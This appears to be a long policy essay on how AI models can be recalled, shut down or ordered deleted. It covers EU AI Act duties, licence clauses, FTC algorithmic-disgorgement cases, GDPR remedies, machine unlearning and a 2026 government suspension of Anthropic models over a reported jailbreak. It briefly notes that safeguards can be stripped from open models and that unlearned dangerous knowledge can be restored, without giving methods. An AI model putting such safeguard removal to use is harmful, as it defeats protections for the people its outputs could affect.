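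Leading developers also have their own safety frameworks. These mostly cover what must happen before release, and developers' commitments about models already running differ. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires adequate safeguards before deploying a model with a high level of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for reviewing the safety case (the documented argument that a model is safe enough) after deployment and updating the safeguards.

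Anthropic and xAI have been more explicit about stopping. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, since replaced, covered a model that turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem was security against theft, it would delete the weights. Deleting them would have conflicted with Anthropic's later promise to keep the weights of its publicly released models. xAI's 2025 framework lists a temporary full shutdown as a possible response if continued operation would materially increase the likelihood of a catastrophe.

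All four companies' frameworks deal mainly with systems the companies operate themselves. A hospital that runs a licensed copy on its own computers could not learn from them whether the developer would warn it, or how soon.

### When an adopter takes on the developer's duties

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it rebrands or substantially modifies the system, or if it makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose. A hospital group that sold the triage system to other hospitals under its own brand would have to correct or recall it under Article 20, even if it had not changed the code.

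The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition leaves many cases open, and in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on it, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The software company can prepare by including a second model in its original assessment as a planned replacement for M. Switching models in an emergency is then less likely to count as a substantial modification.

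The Omnibus specifies what help the first provider must give the new one, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. It also makes breaching this duty punishable by a fine. The duty does not apply if the first provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

However, a disclaimer may not be enough to keep a system out of the high-risk category. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, terms of service that exclude high-risk uses would not count under the draft if the provider's marketing or examples promote those uses.

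A separate test applies to models. The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, so the European Commission gave its own reading in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In principle, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of this if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

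Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training data. Fine-tuning M normally leaves the number of weights unchanged, so a modifier exceeds the threshold when it trains M on more than about a third as much data as the developer used.

Suppose M has 405 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token:

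- Training M took 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is 1.2 × 10²⁵.
- The firm that made M-Legal trained M further on court judgments containing a billion tokens. That took about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or one fifteen-thousandth of the original amount. The firm is far below the line and doesn't become the provider of a new model.
- Another company trains M on six trillion more tokens of scientific papers and computer code. That takes about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 40% of the original amount. The company becomes the provider of a new model.

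If M-Legal's maker doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation went into M, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations, which is still about 1,400 times what the firm used. For other models, it is a third of 10²³.

The company in the last example has to document only its own modification and the data it added. But M has systemic risk, so the Commission presumes that the new model does too. The company must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties that come with systemic risk. The Commission could also ask the company to recall the new model.

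M-Legal's maker has none of these duties. Its system may also fall outside most of the Act, because, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, belong to a prohibited category or are subject to transparency duties. If a flaw in M also affects M-Legal, the Act's rules for models don't require the firm to pass on a warning.

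The threshold is clear and easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computation, as the hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss show. Such a change could significantly increase a model's systemic risk while using thousands of times less computation than the threshold. For now, the people whose versions most need to be stopped are therefore among the least likely to have any duty to stop them. The Commission calls its criterion indicative, so it could perhaps still treat them as providers, but its FAQ describes the one-third figure as the test. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently qualify and expects the number to grow.

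### What licences add

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, suggests that developers and licensees settle some of these questions by contract. Licences for downloadable models already contain clauses about stopping use, though most of these deal with user misconduct.

The Llama 3.1 licence lets Meta terminate the agreement if the user breaches it, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". Google's terms for its first Gemma models also required deletion after termination and expressly included "Model Derivatives". Meta's clause doesn't name derivatives, so the maker of a fine-tuned Llama model would have slightly more room to argue that they needn't delete it, although the model's file plainly contains much of the original.

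Neither clause would help much with a recall. If M had a similar licence and its developer found a dangerous flaw, the developer could not terminate the hospital's licence, because the hospital would not have breached its terms.

Some responsible-use licences go further. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the licence for the first public version of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, reserves the developer's right to restrict "(remotely or otherwise)" any use that violates it. It also calls for users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. This term is closer to a recall because it also applies to users who have complied with the licence. But the developer cannot remotely restrict the use of an ordinary file of weights.

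Many open models have no such clauses. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright permission is irrevocable, and DeepSeek released R1 under the equally permissive MIT licence.

No developer is publicly known to have used a termination clause to get a model deleted from an adopter's own machine. Meta's notices in 2023 went to hosts and relied on copyright. To enforce a deletion clause, a developer would have to find the copy, prove the breach and sue, possibly in another country. Someone who got the file from a torrent may never have accepted the licence, and the developer would then have only a copyright claim that no court has tested. Even if the developer won in court, it would have only a promise of deletion unless somebody could inspect the disks.

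California requires a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled the system's hidden labels. The developer must also write the labelling requirement into its licences. Because the 96 hours start only on discovery, a developer that never checks may never have to act. A developer that published an image model under an irrevocable licence would have given up the right to revoke that the law requires it to use. No revocation under this rule is publicly known.

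A negotiated licence can do much more than a public one. The hospital group could agree with M's developer to stop M within a fixed number of hours after a safety notice, even if nobody has breached the contract, and to confirm in writing that it has done so. The group would presumably ask for a replacement model and a limit on the reasons for such a notice. It should also read the clause that caps what the developer owes if the model is stopped.

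### Preparing for a recall

For any of this to work, the developer must be able to reach the people who run its model. It can write to its direct customers, but it may need cloud companies to warn those who get the model through them. For an open model, the developer can ask people to register a contact address before they download the weights, as some developers do on Hugging Face. This would not reach people who got the file elsewhere, but it takes little effort, and those who register honestly are probably the most likely to act on a warning.

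Tartaro recommends deciding in advance what would trigger a recall and naming the people with authority to order one. Recall notices should give the reason, what recipients must do and where they can get help. The developer should then track how many recipients have acted. If 37 of the 40 hospitals have confirmed that the triage system is off, someone needs to call the other three.

The developer also needs a rollback plan, which means keeping an earlier version ready to run. It should know beforehand whether that version has the same flaw and whether customers' software still works with it. An adopter with its own copy needs the same plan, because the developer can't restore the earlier version for it.

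An adopter can't act on a warning about M if it doesn't know that it uses M. Its inventory should record:

- the exact version of each model, with the file's fingerprint if the adopter holds the weights;
- the model from which each derivative came, so that a warning about M also leads to M-Legal;
- the models inside products that it buys from other companies;
- where each copy runs, and who may switch it off.

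Developers of hosted models often offer a general name that always points to the newest version. This is convenient, but an adopter that uses it may be unable to tell later which version produced a particular answer. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, which should help them identify the version.

Adopters also need a fallback that the same event won't stop. Mythos 5 could not have stood in for Fable 5 in June because the government's order covered both. M-Legal is a bad substitute for M because it may have inherited the flaw. A model from another developer, running on another company's servers, is safer. The adopter has to test it regularly on real cases, since instructions written for one model can produce worse results with another.

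In some workplaces, people must be the last fallback. Frimpong warns that organisations tend to assume that staff will recover their old skills once an AI system is gone. He cites an argument from 1983 that people who no longer do a routine task are badly prepared to take over when the machine fails. Nurses at the forty hospitals would therefore need to use a paper triage form from time to time while the software was still working. This takes staff time and will seem wasteful in every year without a shutdown.

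Practice matters for the decision to stop, too. Perez describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a metro station near Boston in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him, and none pressed the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. A nurse who suspects a fault in the triage system faces a harder choice, because the fault is less visible and stopping the system will delay everyone in the waiting room. She is more likely to act if the hospital has told her that she may switch it off and has let her practise what comes next.

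## Can a court or regulator order a model destroyed when others hold copies?

A deletion order concerns how a company built its model. If the company trained the model on data it had no right to use, a regulator can require the company to destroy it, even if the model works perfectly. But the order binds only that company and those acting with it, so it mostly doesn't cover customers and strangers who already have copies. Regulators have found only partial ways to deal with them.

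### Why deleting the data is not enough

Suppose a company collects a million photographs under false pretences and trains a facial recognition model on them. A regulator then makes the company delete the photographs. The company can still sell the model, because the weights retain whatever the model learned from the photographs.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, used to let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data, according to a note by the law firm Weil, *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). That changed in January 2021, when a settlement required Everalbum, a Californian company, to delete algorithms as well. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, explained that the agency routinely makes companies give up money they earn by deceptive marketing, and that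 it could apply the same principle to data. Lawyers call giving up such gains disgorgement, so this remedy is known as "algorithmic disgorgement". Another commissioner, Rohit Chopra, called the decision a "course correction", according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*.

### Everalbum, 2021

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to a summary by the privacy group EPIC, *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), the company told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for many users, who could not turn it off, and that the company kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum also used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology that it marketed to other organisations,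 including police and military clients, as Zachary Sorenson noted in a Harvard law journal's online digest. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set three deadlines for deletion:

- within 30 days, the photographs and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to them (a face embedding is a list of numbers that software calculates from a picture of a face, so that it can compare one face with another);
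- also within 90 days, any model or algorithm that the company had developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users.

After each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law or a pending lawsuit required it to preserve, but it had to list what it was keeping and why. Once that requirement ended, it had 30 days to delete the material and had to swear that it had done so.

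The wording about models is broad enough to cover a model trained on the pictures of any Ever user, including people who would have agreed if Everalbum had asked. This meant nobody had to work out which photographs had shaped which weights, which would have been nearly impossible. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist quoted in *A.I.'s un-learning problem* (Pastis, 2023), objects that deletion orders assume the developer can identify the data it collected illegally. Everalbum could do that because the photographs all came from its own app. A developer that scraped billions of web pages might not know where half of its data came from.

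The order bound Everalbum, its successors, its staff, and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them who had actual notice of it. It did not require the company to contact customers who had bought the technology. If a police department had a copy of the software on its own machines, nothing in the order required the department to delete it.

### Rite Aid, 2024

The FTC tried to fill this gap in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the FTC alleged that between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid used an often inaccurate facial recognition database to pick out customers it suspected of shoplifting, and made employees follow them and sometimes humiliate them. The settlement bans the company from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

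Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the photographs and videos it had used with the system, together with any data, models or algorithms "derived in whole or in part therefrom". It had to swear to this under penalty of perjury, as Everalbum did. It also had 60 days to:

- identify every third party, other than government entities, that had received the pictures or anything derived from them;
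- send each one the FTC's complaint and the order;
- instruct it to delete the material, and demand written confirmation.

Rite Aid had to send the FTC a copy of each instruction and forward every confirmation or other response within ten days of receiving it.

This gives the FTC a list of who has copies and who has refused to delete them, which is much more than it had with Everalbum. But the recipients get an instruction from Rite Aid, not an order from the FTC. A recipient that refuses may still be taking a risk, because the order also covers anyone who has actual notice of it and acts in concert with Rite Aid, and the letter provides that notice. A firm that hid a copy for Rite Aid would presumably be covered, while a firm that used its own copy for its own purposes probably would not.

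The exception for government entities is large, since police forces are obvious recipients of pictures of suspected shoplifters. The order also did not apply to facial recognition models that suppliers had built without Rite Aid's pictures.

Everalbum and Rite Aid both agreed to their orders and gave up the right to challenge them, so neither case tested whether a judge would uphold an order to destroy a model if its owner objected.

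### OkCupid and Clarifai, 2026

In a more recent FTC case, the company with the models, Clarifai, was not a party. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million of its users' photographs to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The two had no formal agreement, and OkCupid did not tell its users. The FTC opened an investigation after a newspaper article in 2019 and settled in March 2026. The FTC's *Joint Motion to Enter Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) names only OkCupid's owner, Humor Rainbow, and the related company Match Group Americas as defendants.

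The defendants promised not to misrepresent their privacy practices. They paid nothing, because the FTC has no authority to impose a penalty for this kind of violation. Unlike many earlier privacy orders, the settlement does not require them to set up a compliance programme or notify anyone, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026). Douglas Farrar, a former FTC official, complained in The New Republic's *Trump’s FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case* that the agency had left Clarifai with models trained on stolen data.

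Although the settlement did not seek deletion, Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Both statements are in a Reuters report carried by CNA, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, in which an FTC spokesman called the criticism baseless. Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing, so publicity and political pressure seem to have prompted the reported deletions.

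It is hard to know how much the deletions achieved. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. It said it had not shared the photographs with anyone, which leaves open whether it had shared the models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that models derived from the photographs may survive elsewhere. After more than eleven years, Clarifai probably no longer needed whatever it built in 2014.

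### The European approach

In the EU, the adopter has duties of its own. National authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires any organisation that decides how to use personal data to have a lawful basis for using it. The European Data Protection Board, on which these authorities sit, advised them on AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. The opinion leaves almost every outcome to a case-by-case assessment, but it sets out the order in which authorities should consider the questions.

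According to the EDPB (2024), if a developer trained a model unlawfully, a data protection authority may fine it, temporarily limit its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset it had no right to use. If partial erasure is not possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if this is proportionate. The authority may consider the risk to the people in the data, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could correct the breach by retraining the model.

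Whether a court or regulator can order an adopter to destroy its copy depends on whether the model still contains personal data. A model can contain such data without storing it as readable text, for instance if somebody can extract a person's address with the right questions.

If personal data remains in the model, the adopter has to show that its own use is lawful, whatever the developer did. The EDPB expects the adopter to have made an appropriate check before using the model, covering where the data came from and whether an authority or court had already found a breach. The check should be more thorough where the model poses greater risks to the people in the data. A developer's formal declaration that a high-risk system complies with data protection law may count in the adopter's favour, but isn't conclusive. An adopter relying on "legitimate interest", a common legal basis for using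 personal data, has to consider the original breach when weighing that interest against people's rights.

If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the original breach should not affect later use. The developer or adopter has to demonstrate that the model is anonymous, since an authority should not accept the claim alone. The authority can still take measures against the developer over the original training.

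This reflects a different purpose from the FTC's. Slaughter's argument was about gain, so it applies to a model even if nobody can recover photographs from it. The EU's opinion is mostly about people whose data somebody is still using. An adopter with an anonymous model is therefore safer in the EU than it would be if the FTC's reasoning extended to adopters.

### What would happen to the copies of M

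Suppose M's developer unlawfully obtained patient records and used them as part of M's training data. Another firm has now trained a small model to imitate M's answers, in addition to the copies in the five settings described earlier.

| Who has the copy | Order like Everalbum's | Order like Rite Aid's | EU data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's developer | Must delete it and swear to that | Same | May have to delete it, if a milder measure won't do |
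| Reseller and hospital group | No duty, unless they act in concert with the developer | Developer tells them to delete it and asks for confirmation; they can refuse | Must show that their own use is lawful |
| Firm that downloaded M anonymously | No duty | Gets no letter, because the developer doesn't know it has M | Same duty as the hospital, if the authority can find it |
| Maker of M-Legal | No duty | Gets a letter only if the developer knows of it | Same, unless M-Legal is anonymous |
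| Maker of the imitation | No duty | Same as M-Legal's maker, if the order covers imitations | Same, unless the imitation is anonymous |

The hospital group acquired M in good faith, and under either kind of American order it can probably keep the model. If the group is a public body, an order like Rite Aid's would not even require the developer to write to it. In Europe, good faith helps only if the group checked. Once an authority publishes a finding against the developer, the group can hardly claim not to know about it, and continuing to use M becomes harder to defend.

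The imitation is the most difficult case. Its maker never had the patient records and copied only M's answers, not its weights. Everalbum's order covered models developed "using" the unlawful data, and a company could argue that it had not used data it never saw. Rite Aid's phrase, "derived in whole or in part", fits better, because the imitation derives from M and M derives from the records. The wording matters most when the developer itself makes the imitation, because a company that expected an order could train one first, delete M, and keep much of what M could do. No FTC decision against these companies ruled on this tactic.

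### When the model contains the work

Copyright owners could seek destruction on another ground, by arguing that the model is an unlawful copy of their work. The LLaMA dispute instead concerned whether Meta had copyright in its own weights. Whether a model's weights can be a copy of a novel depends partly on what they retain from training.

Researchers say that a model has memorised something when it encodes details of its training data that let it produce a close likeness. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, warn lawyers that this is a narrow technical term. An image generator that imitates a painter's style has not memorised the paintings in this sense. Training does not single out the works that a model memorises, so a developer can't look them up and has to test for them.

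Some researchers use "regurgitation" for a model's ability to output its training data and "memorisation" for a perfect copy inside the model, whether or not the model ever outputs it. The distinction could determine which remedy makes sense. A filter on a hosted service may be enough if the legal wrong is the output, but not if it is the copy in the weights, because the filter doesn't remove that copy.

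The second view would also put adopters in a worse position than an FTC order does, because an FTC order follows from one company's conduct. A memorised chapter would be in every downloaded file of M, so the publisher could in principle object to every holder's copy, even one acquired innocently. M-Legal might still contain the chapter after its extra training, but the imitation might not if its maker had asked M only about contract law.

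But destroying all of M over one chapter would be a drastic response, and the same problem comes up with unlawfully collected data.

### Too much or too little

Suppose the patient records made up a billion of the 15 trillion tokens on which the developer trained M, or one part in 15,000. An order like Everalbum's would still require the developer to destroy M, because the phrase "in whole or in part" sets no minimum. The developer could train a lawful replacement without the records, but it would have to pay for nearly the whole training run again.

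The European list of factors is better suited to such a case. An authority could weigh the small amount of data against the sensitivity of medical records, and might prefer to give the developer time to retrain. The list doesn't include the losses of adopters like the hospital group, but it isn't exhaustive, so an authority could consider them. I think any regulator's list should include them, but the case for this is stronger here than in a safety recall, because keeping M for another three months while the hospital finds a substitute prolongs a privacy violation without endangering patients.

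Deletion may also be too weak a penalty for a large company if the company can easily replace the model. A post on LexBlog argues that big firms can absorb the loss of a model or two, collect new data and rebuild within days or weeks, and notes that Everalbum paid no fine. That may be right for a 2021 facial recognition model, but it is much less plausible for a leading language model. OpenAI's chief executive reportedly said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and newer models can take months to replace. For a company with only one such model, a deletion order could be worse than any likely fine.

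Delay weakens the threat of a deletion order, because the order takes away the model but not the money the company has already earned from it. If the case lasts five years, the company will have moved on to newer models, and the order will hurt only if it also covers those. An early order to stop using the model while the case continues would remove more of the gain, and the company could resume using it if it won.

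### Proving that a model is gone

A company cannot conclusively prove that it has kept no copy of a model, so the FTC relies on sworn statements that the model has been deleted. An executive who swears falsely risks prosecution, and engineers who know about a hidden copy can report it.

The Everalbum order adds other checks to the oath. The company has to keep records showing that it complied and produce them within ten days of a written request. FTC staff can interview employees who agree to talk, and can pose as customers. The order lasts at least 20 years. Rite Aid's chief executive has to certify compliance with that company's order every year, according to the FTC.

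These checks work best against a company that keeps selling the model, because an investigator posing as a customer can test whether a supposedly new product gives the same unusual answers as the old one. The investigator can't find a copy stored offline this way.

Most forgotten copies are probably innocent ones, left in a nightly backup, on a test server or on a former employee's laptop. A company that keeps an inventory of its copies can at least swear to something specific. Without an inventory, an honest executive may sign a false statement. The exception for evidence also complicates deletion, because a company being sued over the same model may have to keep a copy for years.

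Proof of deletion is weaker still when third parties hold the copies. Under an order like Rite Aid's, the hospital group would send M's developer a letter confirming deletion, and the developer would pass it on. The order doesn't require the letter to be sworn, and it gives the developer no right to inspect the hospital's machines.

### Removing the data's influence instead

Destroying a whole model would be unnecessary if a developer could remove only what the model learned from the unlawful data. Attempts to do this are called machine unlearning.

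UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic information from 500,000 people, told the biomedical data scientist James Zou that some participants had withdrawn. He had already trained a model on their data. In 2019 he and his colleagues published ways to delete data from simple models that sort items into clusters, but these methods didn't work for the deep learning systems behind today's chatbots. Bari told Pastis in 2023 that retraining from scratch was the only way to remove data from a trained model.

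Retraining without the patient records is still the clearest standard, because the new model can't have learned from them. Other methods are meant to approximate this result with less computation. A developer might train M further to make it worse at reproducing the records, while checking that it still does everything else well. But it is hard to tell whether M has lost the information or has only stopped producing it in response to the questions the developer tried.

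In 2026, Casper and colleagues found that outside testers could usually restore dangerous knowledge that developers had tried to remove from open models, which suggests that the information often remains. Patient records differ from knowledge of weapons, so the result may not carry over exactly, but anyone who has M's weights could try to recover the records in a similar way. The risk is lower for a hosted model whose customers can't train it.

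The EDPB lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", along with output filters, among the measures that can reduce harm to people. An authority could accept these techniques as part of a proportionate remedy, but they would not achieve what Slaughter argued for, because M would keep any general skill at medical language it gained from the records and the developer would keep the profit.

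Unlearning also produces a new file and leaves existing copies unchanged. M's developer could publish a corrected version, and the hospital group might gladly install it, since replacing a model is easier than doing without one. But someone who wanted the patient records would keep the old version.

Developers can make deletion easier if they plan for it before training. The German company Xayn, which Pastis describes, used a shared base model for its search and recommendation service and trained a separate small model for each user. When a user asked for their data to be deleted, the company could delete that user's small model without changing the others. This works for data that comes from individual customers, but it can't remove anything from the base model.

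## When is it legitimate to shut down a system that others rely on?

Everalbum lost its models because of how it had built them. Nobody accused Anthropic of building Fable 5 unlawfully, and its customers had done nothing wrong. When a government stops a system like that, the people who relied on it can fairly ask for more than a legally valid order.

Hardly anyone in the June dispute denied that governments need some power to take a dangerous model offline. Anthropic accepted this, and Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Dario Amodei had called for such a power days before the directive arrived. The disagreement is about the conditions, and six of them come up repeatedly:

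- lawful authority: the legislature has given the official this power for this purpose;
- evidence open to challenge: the developer, and preferably an independent expert, can see it and answer it;
- a measure no wider than the danger;
- notice, where time allows;
- review by someone other than the official who gave the order;
- stated terms for the system's return.

In an emergency, notice and review may have to come after the shutdown. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, would give the White House some deference if it said there was an emergency, but would then look at the evidence.

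### The June directive

The government never published its letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for an export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security explains that Commerce had often used these letters to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

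The case for the government's authority, as the export lawyer Loveless puts it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology. But Fable 5's customers never received the weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

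The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model amounts to a slow export, because a foreign rival can distil the model by collecting its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this, because the department's rules let a company give a foreign national in the United States a compiled program, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The department also cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including China and Russia, but barred every foreign national, including Canadians. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain.

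The two sides described the evidence so differently that they might have been discussing different reports. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that officials had described it only verbally. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.)

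In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center's researchers found even the original safeguards extremely strong. Both statements could be true if the researchers reached this view only after the order, but the government has published no evaluation that would settle the question. Officials can have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, but they could still have shown the details to Anthropic's engineers or to an outside expert with a security clearance.

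The order's breadth is hard to defend, however one reads the evidence. It barred a security engineer at a Canadian power company, but would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones. It also barred foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom, Rozenshtein notes, might have been needed to fix the problem. And it covered Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic had chosen Mythos 5's users itself. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, these users were about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, in sectors such as energy, water and health. They were using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

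This may be partly because export law gave officials no better way to sort users than by nationality. That would be an argument for a better law, but it doesn't explain why the government left alone other companies' models that could do the same things in Anthropic's tests.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had fair notice. Sacks said the government had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that officials gave no details in the first call and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether someone told officials that Amodei was at a wellness retreat. thezvi considers the evidence of a jailbreak worthless but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. This view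 has some merit, because a company can restart a hosted model as soon as it has cleared up a misunderstanding. But a voluntary pause would also have required warning customers, and they in fact got no warning.

Kessler said that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Review in court is limited because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the rules under which judges review agency actions. A challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

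Sacks wrote on X that the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", Tom's Hardware reported. This set out a condition for restoring access, but a post on X is not binding. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the specific criteria and the name of whoever would decide. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), requested an answer by 26 June. That day, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

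Lutnick's letter of 30 June lifted the remaining controls but reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Adopters therefore regained access to the model without knowing what would cause them to lose it again.

The directive may turn out to have been lawful, but it did badly on the other five conditions. Secret evidence could justify the haste, but not the lack of criteria or the sorting of users by nationality.

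### The allies' complaint

Foreign users could not vote out the government that cut them off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light, Newsday reported. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

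Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. His statement, as reported in Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, names no hospital. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so the complaint is mostly about what would happen to a model that allies had used for years.

The United States doesn't owe Canadians or Germans access to everything American companies make, but it had been asking them to depend on American technology. Trump created a programme in July 2025 to sell allies ready-made packages of American computing equipment, software and models, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A government that invites this reliance has a duty at least to warn its partners before cutting them off, unless the danger is too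 urgent.

At a summit in mid-June, the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he hoped for intensive coordination with Washington. According to Clubic, the summit ended without an agreement. Under such a scheme, allies would know in advance who could expect to keep a model, although the American government could presumably still remove a partner from the list.

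European researchers disagree about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete at this level and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible threats over trade. Open weights would help as long as someone publishes good ones, but Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep publishing them.

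### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have more experience with stopping the use of products that customers everywhere depend on. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines emergency instructions for pilots and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In an analysis that a congressional committee made public a year later, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

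An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day and the EU did so on 12 March, when the FAA still said it had no basis to follow. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after satellite tracking and wreckage suggested that the flight had gone down in a similar way to a Lion Air MAX the previous October. Investigators had not yet established the cause and would not publish their preliminary report for another three weeks. The FAA's order covered only the MAX versions in service, so older 737s kept flying, and airlines could get permits to move empty MAX aircraft.

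The US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could no longer overpower the pilots. The FAA published the proposed changes for public comment, tested the aircraft, and evaluated the new pilot training with regulators from Canada, Brazil and the EU. It lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, but each aircraft still needed the new software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a flight without passengers before returning to service, and pilots needed the new training. The European regulator made its own decision in January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023.

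Like the MAX, Fable 5 returned after a repair and a test, though much faster. But airlines could read what was wrong with the MAX and what had to be done before it flew again, while Fable 5's customers had to follow the news. Foreign regulators could also decide for themselves when the MAX was safe, but they had no such role with Fable 5 in June.

### The drilling moratorium

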